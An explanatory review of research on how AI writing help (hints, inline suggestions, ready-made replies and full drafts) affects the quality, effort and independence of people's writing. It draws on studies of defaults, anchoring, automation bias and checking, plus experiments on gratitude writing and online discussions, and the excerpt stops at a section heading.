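# Hints, Suggestions and Ready-Made Drafts: How a Language Model's Help Changes What People Write and Check

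## The ways a language model can help someone write or answer

A language model is a computer program, trained on large quantities of text, that continues or answers the text it receives. People use these models in chat services like ChatGPT, or through buttons in email and word-processing programs, to write letters, essays and reports and to answer questions they would otherwise have to work out themselves. A model can generate a question for the writer, a comment on a sentence, the rest of that sentence, or a whole text for the person to approve. Researchers in computing, psychology, education and medicine have run experiments on how each kind of help affects the quality of the result, the effort required, and how far the text still belongs to the person who signs it.

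### One email, five kinds of help

Suppose a shop employee has to answer a customer who wants a refund for a kettle that arrived nine days late with a cracked lid.

The lightest form of help is a *hint*, which is a question, topic or comment that leaves the wording to the person. For example, before the employee has typed anything, the program displays "Is she still within the refund period?" Or the employee first writes a reply telling the customer to take it up with the courier, and the program comments that the reply blames somebody else and contains no apology.

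Commercial products already offer hints. Microsoft's *Get email coaching with Copilot in Outlook* describes a feature that reviews an email the person has typed and comments on its tone, its clarity and how the reader is likely to feel. A button applies all the comments at once and regenerates the email, turning the hints into ready-made text. A tool that its makers label "feedback" may therefore provide either hints or ready-made text.

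The third kind of help is a phrase suggested within the line being typed. The employee types "I am sorry that" and the program offers "your kettle arrived damaged", which the employee can accept with a keystroke or type over. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that brought these suggestions to Gmail to reduce repetitive typing.

Fourth, the program can show three short replies to choose from, such as "We'll refund you today", "We'll send you a new lid" and "Sorry, we can't refund this". Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, built such a system for Google's Inbox app, where one tap was enough to use a reply as the complete email. It assisted with 10% of all replies from mobile phones. According to *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), the system first estimates whether the email is likely to get a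 short reply, then picks the best-scoring candidates, typically around 100, from a stock of replies. Finally, it removes near-duplicates and makes sure that two affirmative replies come with a negative one, like the refusal above. Inline phrases and short replies are both *suggestions*, pieces of text that the person can accept, change or ignore while writing.

Finally, the program can write the whole email, including the apology, explanation, refund and closing line. This is a *draft*, a complete text for the person to approve, edit or replace. Microsoft says that in Outlook the person can regenerate the draft, change its length or tone from a menu, or type an instruction about what to alter, and then keep, edit and send it. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email on phones, cites an earlier experiment in which whole-message suggestions turned people into editors.

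A *prompt* is the instruction that the employee types to get or change a draft. A *suggested prompt* is a ready-made instruction that the interface offers, such as a button marked "Make the apology warmer", so that the employee need not work out how to phrase the request. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental short-story editor with a similar feature. Writers could type a prompt or press a Help button without typing anything. If they pressed the button, the program guessed what they needed from the text so far and from their pauses, deletions and cursor movements. It also prepared help unasked when they stopped typing, and showed a small dot when that help was ready. Like a suggested prompt, the Help button saves people from having to phrase a request, but it doesn't let them read what they are asking for.

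### Nudging in both directions

A model's hints influence what a person writes, but in an open chat the person's prompts largely determine what kind of help the model gives. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, gave 100 people a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini while they wrote stories of 250 to 350 words. Of the participants' 357 requests, 38% were for edits, 30% for a full story, 14% for an opinion or help with the story, and 3% for spelling or grammar checks. Nine in ten participants asked for at least one full draft. An experiment that only gives people access to a chatbot therefore tests several kinds of help at once and cannot separate their effects.

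Behavioural economists use "nudge" more broadly, to mean any feature of the way choices are presented that predictably changes what people choose, without forbidding an option or altering the economic stakes much. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler and Sunstein (2014) list tools for doing this, including giving feedback and setting defaults, a default being whatever happens if the person does nothing. On this definition, the comment about the missing apology is a nudge, and so is the pre-filled draft, because the employee may write something else but can send the draft with one tap. An empty reply box is also a nudge because it is a starting point, and Sunstein and Thaler argue in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* that default rules, framing and starting points inevitably influence choices when preferences are ill-formed.

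This broad sense of "nudging" covers both hints and drafts, which makes it awkward for comparing the two. From here on, "nudging" means only helping someone by giving hints.

### Three arrangements to compare

To find out whether a model's help is worth having, an experimenter needs results for the person alone, the model alone, and the person with the model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that reported all three, and they discuss one in which people judged two sorts of material with the same interface and an equally accurate AI system. (These were classifiers rather than writing assistants, but the arithmetic is the same.)

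| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel task, people working with the system were 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the system alone, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would have let the system decide. Without the middle column, only the gain would show and the result would look like a success. In the bird task, the combination did better than either alone, which researchers call *complementarity* or synergy. It beat the better of the two by 9 points, but without the first column the gain would seem to be 17. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the system at a task are also better at telling when to trust it, though their data do not test this directly.

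Most studies of generative AI don't test the model alone. The same three researchers returned to the question in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review in which AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. Of the 1,955 effects they collected, only 171 came with a result for the AI by itself. They express effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of person alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on 54 experiments, which may differ from the rest in ways nobody has measured, and the human checks on the agents' work were small. Still, it has the same sign as the 2024 result, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

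In the complaint example, "model alone" means sending the draft unread. If customers rate unread drafts as highly as edited ones, the employee's editing did not raise their ratings, though it may have removed a promise the shop could not keep. A person who improved on a 2023 model's drafts may have little to add to a 2026 model's, so every result should be reported with the model and year.

### Measuring quality, effort and independence

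*Quality* is simple to measure where a right answer exists, because researchers can count the right answers. An email has no right answer, so researchers ask readers to rate it, and readers disagree. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), agreement between two human raters was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o, using the same rubric, correlated at 0.71 with the humans' average. Because such ratings are imprecise, a few dozen texts are not enough to detect a small difference between two kinds of help.

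*Effort* means time, keystrokes, or the amount of change a person makes to the model's text. The usual measure of change is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. *Training-Free Token-Level Steering for LLM Personalized Co-Writing* (2026) uses edit distance and keystrokes to estimate how much work a writing assistant saves.

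Suppose the draft contains a promise to "refund" the kettle and the employee changes the word to "return". Both words begin with "re", so only "fund" has to change to "turn". Each cell of the grid below shows the fewest edits needed to change the first letters of "fund" (read downwards) into the first letters of "turn" (read across).

| | start | t | u | r | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
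| **f** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **u** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **n** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **d** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A cell's value is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), and the cell diagonally above to the left, plus 1 if the two letters differ (a replacement) or plus 0 if they match. The bottom right cell holds the answer, 3. One way to make the change in three edits is to replace f with t, insert r before the n, and delete the d.

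The number is exact, but it doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Changing "We are now able to refund you" to "We are not able to refund you" takes a single replacement and reverses the meaning. Changing "Sorry" to "Please accept our apologies" takes at least 22 edits, because the new phrase is 22 characters longer, but tells the customer nothing new. The count is also only a rough measure of the work of editing. In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared it with the time that writers in an existing set of logs had spent revising a model's suggestions. They found a correlation of 0.59, which leaves about two thirds of the variation in editing time unexplained. Their own version, which gives more weight to corrections of facts and meaning than to surface changes, reached 0.69.

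*Independence* is the hardest of the three to pin down, and researchers measure at least five things under that heading.

The first is the share of the model's words in the final text. A crude proxy is the acceptance rate, the proportion of displayed suggestions that the person accepts. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) pairs it with a modification rate. If the employee sees ten phrases, accepts six and rewrites three of those, the rates are 60% and 30%. Jo and Raghavan work from the finished text instead. For stories, they attribute each run of ten consecutive words or word-pieces to the model if it appeared in the model's output, unless the person had already written it in the prompt that produced that output. A sentence that the employee pastes into the chat and gets back unchanged therefore still counts as the employee's. Counts of this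 kind miss borrowed ideas. *Who Owns the Text?* acknowledges that its own measure captures little of the model's influence when a writer reads a suggestion and retypes or paraphrases it.

Overlap between writers is a separate matter, because a hundred employees could each send a good reply and all send nearly the same one. To detect this, researchers compute how similar each text is to every other text in its group and take the average:

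$$Y_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} S(X_i, X_j)$$

Here $X_i$ is one person's text, $n$ is the number of people in the group, and $S$ is a similarity score, often computed by comparing lists of numbers that represent each text's content and style.

A third measure is shift of opinion, which is whether people who wrote with a slanted model hold different views afterwards from people who wrote without it. The fourth is *ownership*, which Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, define as the feeling of personal investment in a text and of being its author. Questionnaires measure this feeling, but it can be wrong. *Authorship Drift* (2026) cites studies in which writers' claims to authorship differed from what they had contributed, so it records both the claims and the contributions.

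The last is the ability to reject a wrong answer. *Over-reliance* is accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Experimenters can measure either one only if they know which outputs were wrong, so most of the evidence comes from questions with known answers rather than from letters.

How much independence matters depends on the task. Few people would mind a model writing an employee's refund email. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with writing about gratitude, argues that independence matters there because recalling what somebody did, working out why it mattered and finding one's own words for it are part of the point, so a better text written with less of that effort may be a worse outcome.

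### Where the help enters

Much research on writing tools uses a model of writing that the rhetoric scholar Linda Flower and the psychologist John Hayes published in 1981. It has three main activities: *planning* (setting goals, finding ideas, ordering them), *putting into words*, which they called translating, and *reviewing* (judging the text and revising it). Writers move back and forth among these, and use a fourth activity, monitoring, to decide when to switch. For example, the employee may discover while phrasing the apology that she has not decided about the refund.

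Language models offer questions and topics while the writer is planning, suggestions mostly while the writer is putting ideas into words, and comments while the writer is reviewing. Reza and colleagues sorted 62 published systems by design strategy and found a similar division. Half of the systems that help put ideas into words write text for direct use, while 12 of the 22 that help judge a text coach the writer step by step. A single researcher did the sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain.

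Writers also need more help at some stages than at others. Yoshida and colleagues had sixteen engineers write short stories for 40 minutes and report each time they got stuck. Finding ideas was the most common problem in the 152 reports, and writers often ran into it early in the session and again later.

The median pause before writers reported a difficulty was 76 seconds when they were unsure what to aim for, 27 seconds when they were short of ideas, and 16 seconds when they were looking for words. A program that offers help after a fixed few seconds of silence will therefore sometimes interrupt a person who is still thinking. One participant said that the editor's reminder to report a difficulty could make them lose their train of thought, so even a question can disrupt writing.

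When a model provides a draft, it has already done the planning and wording, and the person starts by reviewing. The employee's email already grants or refuses the refund, and either apologises or does not, before she has considered either choice. She can still change all of it, but she first has to notice that there was something to decide.

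## Why a suggested text changes what a person writes

The employee can replace the draft with her own reply, but psychologists and economists have four reasons to expect that the draft will change what she sends. It is a default, it acts as an anchor, judging it takes less effort than writing, and people tend to pay less attention when a machine does part of the job. These explanations overlap, and few experiments separate them.

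### Leaving the default in place

When a suggested text fills the reply box, the default changes from no reply to a complete one. The economist Fourie (2026) applies this point to scholarly work in *Writing Is Not Thinking*. Fourie argues that authors who started with a blank page had to construct their own argument, while those who start with a generated draft only have to decide whether to reject the argument in it.

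People keep defaults partly because changing them takes effort and partly because defaults seem like recommendations. The effect can be large even when a lot of money is involved. Fourie cites Madrian and Shea's 2001 finding that automatic enrolment shifted participation in retirement plans by tens of percentage points.

The effect of defaults varies a great deal. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) discusses a meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues in which defaults moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average. Results ranged from −0.5 to 2, and most of that variation remained unexplained. Fourie points out that defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences. An employee who is sure that a customer deserves a refund will probably change a draft that refuses one, while an employee with no opinion may well send it.

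### Anchoring on a first version

A draft can also influence people who rewrite it, through an effect called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got the number 10 and 45 in the group that got 65, although everybody could see that the number was arbitrary. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

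One explanation is that people start from a number they have and stop adjusting it once they reach a plausible answer, which leaves them too close to where they started. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) supports this for starting values that people come up with on their own, so it may not fully apply to a draft that somebody else supplies.

An experiment on design is closer to writing. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) describes a 1991 experiment in which Jansson and Smith asked student designers for ideas for products such as a spill-proof coffee cup. Some also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate faults. These students tended to repeat its key features, even when told to avoid them.

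Fourie expresses the same idea as an equation for how good a version of a text seems to its author:

$$\tilde q_i = q_i + \alpha\, s(x_i, x_0) + \varepsilon_i$$

The true quality of version $i$ is $q_i$, its similarity to the first draft is $s(x_i, x_0)$, the weight the author gives to that similarity is $\alpha$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 and the employee compares a touched-up draft worth 6 out of 10, with a similarity of 0.9, to her own reply worth 7, with a similarity of 0.2. Without random error, the touched-up draft seems worth 7.8 and her own reply 7.4, so she sends the worse one. Writing more versions may not help, because she ranks them all with the same bias.

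Fourie expects $\alpha$ to be larger when the author is unsure what to say. He says nobody has isolated this premium for similarity in an experiment, so the equation is a hypothesis. If the equation is right, clearing the reply box after the employee has read the draft would remove the default but leave the anchor.

### Producing text is cheap, judging it is not

Fourie treats writing as a search among possible versions. If producing a version costs $c_v$ hours, checking it costs $c_s$ hours and the author has $B$ hours in total, she can examine

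$$n = \frac{B}{c_v + c_s}$$

versions. In his example, an author has forty hours. At seven hours to write a version and one to check it, she can examine five. If a model cuts the writing to one hour, she can examine twenty, but she still has to do all the checking herself.

In that optimistic case, the author spends the time she saves on more versions. She may instead stop at the first acceptable one, which is often sensible because someone with a decent draft gains less from another attempt. Fourie is concerned with people who stop sooner than they themselves would think wise, because the effort comes now and the benefit later. Suppose that rewriting the apology takes 10 minutes today and saves 15 minutes of argument with the customer next week. A patient employee rewrites it, but one who counts next week's minutes at 60% of today's values the saving at 9 minutes, less than the 10 it takes,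 and sends the draft as it is.

### Automation bias

The fourth explanation comes from research on aircraft cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes two kinds of error people make with automated aids. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An employee makes an omission error if she overlooks a missing apology because it was not in the program's comments, and a commission error if she sends a draft with a refund offer that the shop's policy rules out.

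Skitka's team had 80 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and gauges and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

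On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Students without it missed only 0.18 of the unannounced events. Across all 100 events, students with the aid still gave more correct responses, 88.67 compared with 83.68. A study that reported only the overall score would have shown that the aid helped but missed the new errors.

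Skitka's team tested remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students. Adding a second crew member, telling people that they must verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one made no reliable difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors, in which students followed a wrong instruction, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but left omission errors unchanged. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. Skitka's result is consistent with this, since the explanation reduced commission errors but did not eliminate them.

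The review treats attention as central. People monitor a machine less well when other tasks compete for their attention. An employee with forty emails waiting is in much the same position as a student who has to operate a joystick while monitoring a machine.

### What writers said about accepting suggestions

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how people handle suggestions as they write. They asked 19 people in the US and UK to write a short statement on how social media affects society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, the editor showed a continuation from a model based on OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). The researchers had instructed the model to argue in favour of social media for some writers and against it for others. Immediately afterwards, each writer watched a replay of the session, and the interviewer paused it to ask what they had been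 thinking. The team also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from a similar earlier experiment, 462 of them without suggestions.

The interviews produced four reasons for accepting a suggestion:

- **Agreement.** Most writers accepted text they broadly agreed with, and for some it was enough that a suggestion did not contradict what they had planned to say.
- **Polish.** Writers admired the sentences, and one took the vocabulary as a sign of someone who had researched the subject.
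- **Saved effort.** "It takes more effort for me to come up with it myself," one writer said, than to read a suggestion and decide.
- **The suggestion as default.** Some regarded the suggested text as something to leave in unless they objected to it.

Writers could agree only with ideas the model showed them, so agreeing with a suggestion did not necessarily show good judgement. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Writers still felt in control because they could reject or change anything. Two said they came to trust the assistant so much that they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

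Three of the 19 found the assistant mainly intrusive. One disagreed with its favourable view of social media and wanted to argue against the suggestions, so they influenced the subject of the writing even though the writer rejected the opinion in them. Another found its ideas unoriginal. The third, a trained writer, complained that it almost never took the text in the intended direction, and tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

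Reading suggestions also takes time. In the logs, people with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for 109 to 112 seconds. For people who wrote without the assistant, the researchers simulated suggestions using the same rule about pauses, and these would have been on screen for 72 seconds. The assistant gave people many sentences to judge, even if judging each one may have been easier than writing it.

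When writers saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high. The odds were 1.65 times as high when counting only the words they typed themselves. Part of this association may exist because the model continued what people had already written, so someone who had brought up loneliness would see more suggestions about it. People with the critical assistant also wrote more about addiction and bullying than people without an assistant did, which is better evidence of influence, though it doesn't show whether their opinions changed too. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their assistant was deliberately one-sided and interrupted often, so ordinary products may have weaker effects.

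### When checking is worth the time

People may also check little because checking often isn't worth it. Let $p$ be the chance that a draft contains an error, $c$ the chance that a check catches it, $L$ the cost of an error that gets through and $k$ the cost of checking. Checking pays when

$$p \times c \times L > k$$

Suppose a mistaken promise takes the employee 60 minutes to sort out, and a careful reading has a 70% chance of catching it. If 5% of drafts contain such a promise, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.7 × 60 = 2.1 minutes per email. At an error rate of 1%, it saves 0.42 minutes, or about 25 seconds. Better drafts therefore get less checking, even from someone who correctly weighs the time checking takes against the time it saves.

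The consequences are easiest to see if a check takes exactly one minute:

| Drafts with an error | Value of checking | Does she check? | Emails sent with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 minutes | Yes | 1.5% |
| 2% | 0.84 minutes | No | 2% |
| 1% | 0.42 minutes | No | 1% |

When the model's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the employee stops checking, so a larger share of customers receive a mistaken promise. She is still better off, because the time she expects to spend per email on checking and repairs falls from 1.9 minutes to 1.2. Her calculation leaves out harm to the customer, so an employer who cares about that harm may want her to check more than she would choose to.

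The model assumes people know the error rate and their own chance of catching an error. Skitka's students overestimated the error rate. They thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. This should have made them check more, but they still followed most of the wrong instructions, either because of automation bias or perhaps because mistakes had little consequence for them. The chance of catching an error may also fall as language models improve, since, as Fourie argues, fluent text contains few visible mistakes to slow the reader down. If that chance fell from 70% to 35%, every value in the second column would halve.

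### When a person improves on the model's answers

Checking can make results worse even when it takes no time or effort, because people sometimes reject right answers. The effect of checking is easiest to calculate for yes/no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one.

Suppose the model is right with probability $a$. When it is right, the person keeps its answer with probability $r$, which contributes $ar$ to the final accuracy. When it is wrong, which happens with probability $1-a$, the person overturns its answer with probability $d$, contributing $(1-a)d$. Joint accuracy is the sum:

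$$ar + (1-a)d$$

The person improves on the model only if this exceeds $a$. Subtracting $ar$ from both sides gives

$$(1-a)d > a(1-r)$$

The left side is the share of answers that the person corrects, and the right side is the share that the person spoils.

If a model is right 75% of the time, and a person keeps 90% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, their joint accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725, lower than the model's own 0.75. Out of 200 questions, the person corrects 10 of the model's 50 errors but changes 15 of its 150 right answers to wrong ones. Accepting every answer unread would have raised the score from 145 to 150. Relying too much on a model is therefore not always a worse mistake than relying on it too little.

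The better the model, the more right answers there are to spoil and the fewer wrong ones to correct. This table gives the share of wrong answers that a person must overturn just to match the model:

| Model's accuracy | Person keeps 90% of right answers | Person keeps 98% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 3% |
| 75% | 30% | 6% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 95% | Impossible | 38% |

Once a model's accuracy passes about 91%, a person who rejects one in ten of its right answers cannot improve on the model, even by catching every error. Someone reviewing a very accurate model therefore needs above all to leave its right answers alone. The pair achieves complementarity only if it does better than both the model alone and the person alone.

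The same calculation applies to Skitka's first experiment. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. On average, students who had it responded correctly to 83.03 of those 88, getting about 5 wrong, and to 5.64 of the other 12. Their total of 88.67 was less than one point above the aid's own score.

Most writing does not fit the yes/no case, because an employee who removes a wrong promise may replace it with another wrong one. For such tasks, $d$ has to be the chance that she both rejects the error and replaces it with something correct.

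### What this implies for hints and drafts

According to a slide from a NASA lecture on automation, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. A draft automates more of the writing than a hint does, so it should save more time and raise quality more when the model is right, and do more damage when the model is wrong or lacks a relevant fact. If a colleague has already promised the customer a new lid by phone and the draft refuses any remedy, the reply will contradict that promise unless the employee notices. A hint such as "What have we already offered her?" would prompt the employee to mention the promise.

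A hint gives the writer no finished text to keep by default and no wording to anchor on, so the final wording should stay closer to the writer's own. A hint can still influence what the person writes about. For example, "Is she still within the refund period?" directs attention to the rules and away from the apology. Hints can also lead to omission errors, because a writer who relies on a list of comments may stop looking for problems that aren't on it. Drafts can lead to both omission and commission errors.

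However, if a model takes over the wording, the writer may have more attention left for checking facts and reasoning. Fourie gives the example of a researcher who needs three hours to write a page of English that a native speaker writes in one. She could spend the two hours she saves on her evidence. Skitka's first experiment offers little support for this idea, since the aid did not improve students' performance with the joystick. But the students were doing both tasks at once, so they had no saved time to spend elsewhere.

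A good draft can also teach by example, like a model answer in a textbook. But Fourie cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people who generated material themselves outperformed people who read it by an average of about 0.40 standard deviations. Most of those studies tested memory for simple verbal material, and the advantage shrank as the material became more complex. Whether people learn more from reading a draft or writing their own probably depends on what they already know. In other research that Fourie cites, beginners often learned more from worked examples than from unguided attempts, while learners with some preparation could benefit from struggling before getting help.

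## Experiments that compare hints with ready-made text

If these explanations are right, a writer who gets only hints should feel more like the author of the text, and a writer who gets ready-made wording should find the job easier. Several teams have tested this by giving both kinds of help to similar people doing the same task, although the tools they compared usually differed in more than one way.

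### Questions or completions in gratitude writing

For *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to write about gratitude for at least 15 minutes. About half wrote a letter to somebody they appreciated, and the others wrote a private reflection on things they were grateful for. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of these tasks and to receive either questions or completions, both generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024).

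The questions were hints, such as "How has your friendship influenced or enhanced your experience with your hobby?" A question appeared in a panel beside the text when the writer stopped typing for 20 seconds or asked for one. The completions were suggestions, which appeared in faded letters after a pause of about one second. When a writer typed "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", the program offered "thank you for always being there for me", which the writer could accept by pressing Tab.

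| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Ownership, on a slider between "me" and "AI" | Higher with questions |
| Ownership, on a separate agreement scale | No detectable difference |
| Control, on a slider and on a scale | No detectable difference |
| Who led the writing, on a slider | No detectable difference |
| Usability and user experience | Higher with completions |
| Balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings | Rose with completions, did not rise with questions |
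| Life satisfaction and gratitude | Rose about equally with both |

The difference in ownership was small and depended on how the researchers asked about it. The kind of help accounted for about 2% of the variation in slider ratings. Among people writing reflections, those given questions placed themselves 22 points closer to "me" on the slider than those given completions, but among letter writers the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The two groups gave similar answers when they rated, on an agreement scale, how far the text felt like their own. These results are compatible, because a writer can regard a letter as entirely hers and still acknowledge that a program supplied some of its phrases.

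The advantage in usability was about as small, and the change in mood was also modest. On a scale from −24 to 24, the balance of feelings improved by 0.8 to 1.6 points with completions and changed by −0.5 to 0 points with questions. The researchers tested six measures of well-being without correcting for the number of tests. The result for the balance of feelings would remain just significant after a simple correction (its p-value of 0.007, multiplied by six, is 0.042), but the result for pleasant feelings alone would not.

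Bui and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.2, score how much each text revealed about the writer's feelings, thoughts and personal life. Texts written with questions scored no higher than texts written with completions, but most scores were close to the maximum of 3, which left little room for a difference to show. They did not have anyone rate the quality of the writing.

Nobody in the experiment wrote without help, so the results cannot show whether questions protected ownership or only reduced it less than completions did. *Who Owns the Text?* found that, compared with unassisted writing, generic suggestions lowered ownership by about one point and judged quality by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. Completions therefore probably lowered ownership among Bui's writers too, but this finding doesn't show whether questions also did.

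The two groups also differed in more than the kind of help they got. Completions came 19 seconds sooner than questions, and people who got completions could also press a button for advice, such as a recommendation to include specific memories, which was itself a hint.

### Accepting more and feeling less like the author

Writers in the completion group accepted an average of 12% of completions in letters and 18% in reflections. Those who accepted a larger share tended to give themselves less credit. The rank correlation with acceptance was −0.43 for ownership on the slider, −0.35 for having led the writing and −0.24 for control. A correlation of −1 would mean that the order of writers on one measure was the exact reverse of their order on the other.

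Accepting text may weaken the feeling of being its author. People with little to say may also both accept more text and care less about the result. Or the slider may be accurate, since a writer who took more phrases from the program should give it more of the credit. A correlation is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

People who accepted more also rated the program somewhat more highly (a correlation of 0.22), but their well-being did not improve more. Bui and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat a high acceptance rate as a sign of success. A company that tuned its product to raise acceptance might end up with users who like the product more but feel less responsible for what they write.

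Some people used completions as hints. One writer said they rarely took the suggested text but that "it spurred my thought process". So whether text works as a hint or a suggestion depends partly on what the person does with it. Still, in written comments, 12% of people with questions said the program made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of people with completions. People with completions more often praised the program's speed (13% against 4%) but also more often complained that it interrupted their thoughts (13% against 6%).

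### What writers and readers got out of four tools

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) measured how AI tools affect both the people who write comments in online discussions and the people who read them. In January 2025 they put 680 people in the US into groups of five. Each group held three ten-minute discussions, on cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and a universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and each of the others had one of four tools based on GPT-4o.

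The first tool was an open chat beside the discussion, and people could ask the chat for anything. The second tool, conversation starters, gave ideas for joining in, and the researchers instructed the model to coach people without supplying specific words. The third tool gave feedback on a person's draft before they posted it. The fourth tool offered three ready-made replies, one agreeing with the comment above, one neutral and one disagreeing.

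| Tool | Share of people who used it | Uses per user | Change in rating of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open chat | 94% | 8.1 | −0.18 |
| Conversation starters | 72% | 3.8 | −0.29 |
| Feedback on own comment | 75% | 3.4 | −0.09 |
| Ready-made replies | 64% | 14.4 | +0.07 |

The third column shows each tool's total uses divided by the number of people who used it. The comparison is rough because a use is a message for the chat but a selected reply for the tool in the last row. The last column compares each tool with the groups that had no AI. Participants rated replies to their own comments from 1 to 5 for their value to the discussion, and the figures are adjusted for age, gender, education, occupation and party.

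Ready-made replies attracted the fewest people, but those people selected one about every two minutes. This would make sense if the hardest part is deciding to use such replies at all, since each further reply takes only a few clicks. These users chose the agreeing reply 49% of the time and the disagreeing one 21% of the time, although the tool always offered one of each.

All four tools made comments longer. Comments averaged 19 words without AI and 29 with the chat. Little of the increase came from visible copying, since only 13% to 16% of comments in the chat groups shared text directly with the chat's answers. People may have paraphrased the answers, or they may have had more to say after asking questions, since about a quarter of their messages were requests to check facts. For conversation starters, 16% to 19% of comments overlapped with the model's text, so some people treated the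 starters as suggestions, although they were intended as hints.

People took feedback more seriously when the subject was serious. In the discussion of cats and dogs, they posted 42% of comments unchanged after reading the feedback. They revised more often when discussing oats, and when discussing basic income they most often revised the argument itself. Writers can easily ignore an optional hint, which protects their independence but limits how much the hint can improve the text.

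Writers mostly preferred other tools to the hints. Before and after the experiment, the researchers asked people whether AI suggestions would make them more likely to take part in online discussions. Agreement rose more among people who had the chat or ready-made replies than among people without AI. Conversation starters and feedback produced no clear increase.

Comments drew more "dislike" reactions in all the groups with a tool than in the groups without AI, and people in the chat and conversation-starter groups judged the comments they read to be less informative and of lower quality. Before adjustment for demographics, replies also got lower ratings with every tool except ready-made replies. After adjustment, only the drop for conversation starters was clearly larger than chance would produce. That result still needs some caution because the calculation treats participants as independent,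 although five of them shared each discussion.

The tool that seemed to do the most harm was therefore one designed to give hints, while ready-made replies did no detectable harm to ratings. This does not fit a simple rule that hints are better. Participation was more even within groups that had conversation starters, and a comment written with a starter had about 1.35 times the odds of getting a reply. The most common starters were questions. A general question can easily attract an answer without adding much to a discussion, which might explain why replies became more likely but less valued.

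No tool served both writers and readers. The chat made people more willing to take part but lowered readers' opinion of the comments. Conversation starters spread participation more evenly, with a similar drop in readers' opinion. Feedback neither made people more willing to take part nor clearly improved readers' opinion. Ready-made replies came closest to serving both groups, since writers liked them and the ratings of replies did not fall, but they also drew more dislikes. They received more "love" reactions too, but this is weak evidence of approval because "love" was the platform's default reaction.

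Møller and colleagues also conclude that AI help lowered the quality of later conversation in a thread, even among people who did not use it. Their experiment did not test this separately, because everybody in a group had the same tool and the ratings combined replies written with and without help. A direct test would give the tool to one member of each group and compare the other four members' comments with comments from groups without AI.

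Suspicion that others were using AI could also explain part of this pattern. Participants in the AI groups thought that 38% to 44% of the people they met were using it, compared with 14% in the groups without AI. Someone with an AI button on her own screen could easily guess that others had one too, and might rate an ordinary reply lower for that reason.

### When the alternative is a model that can write everything

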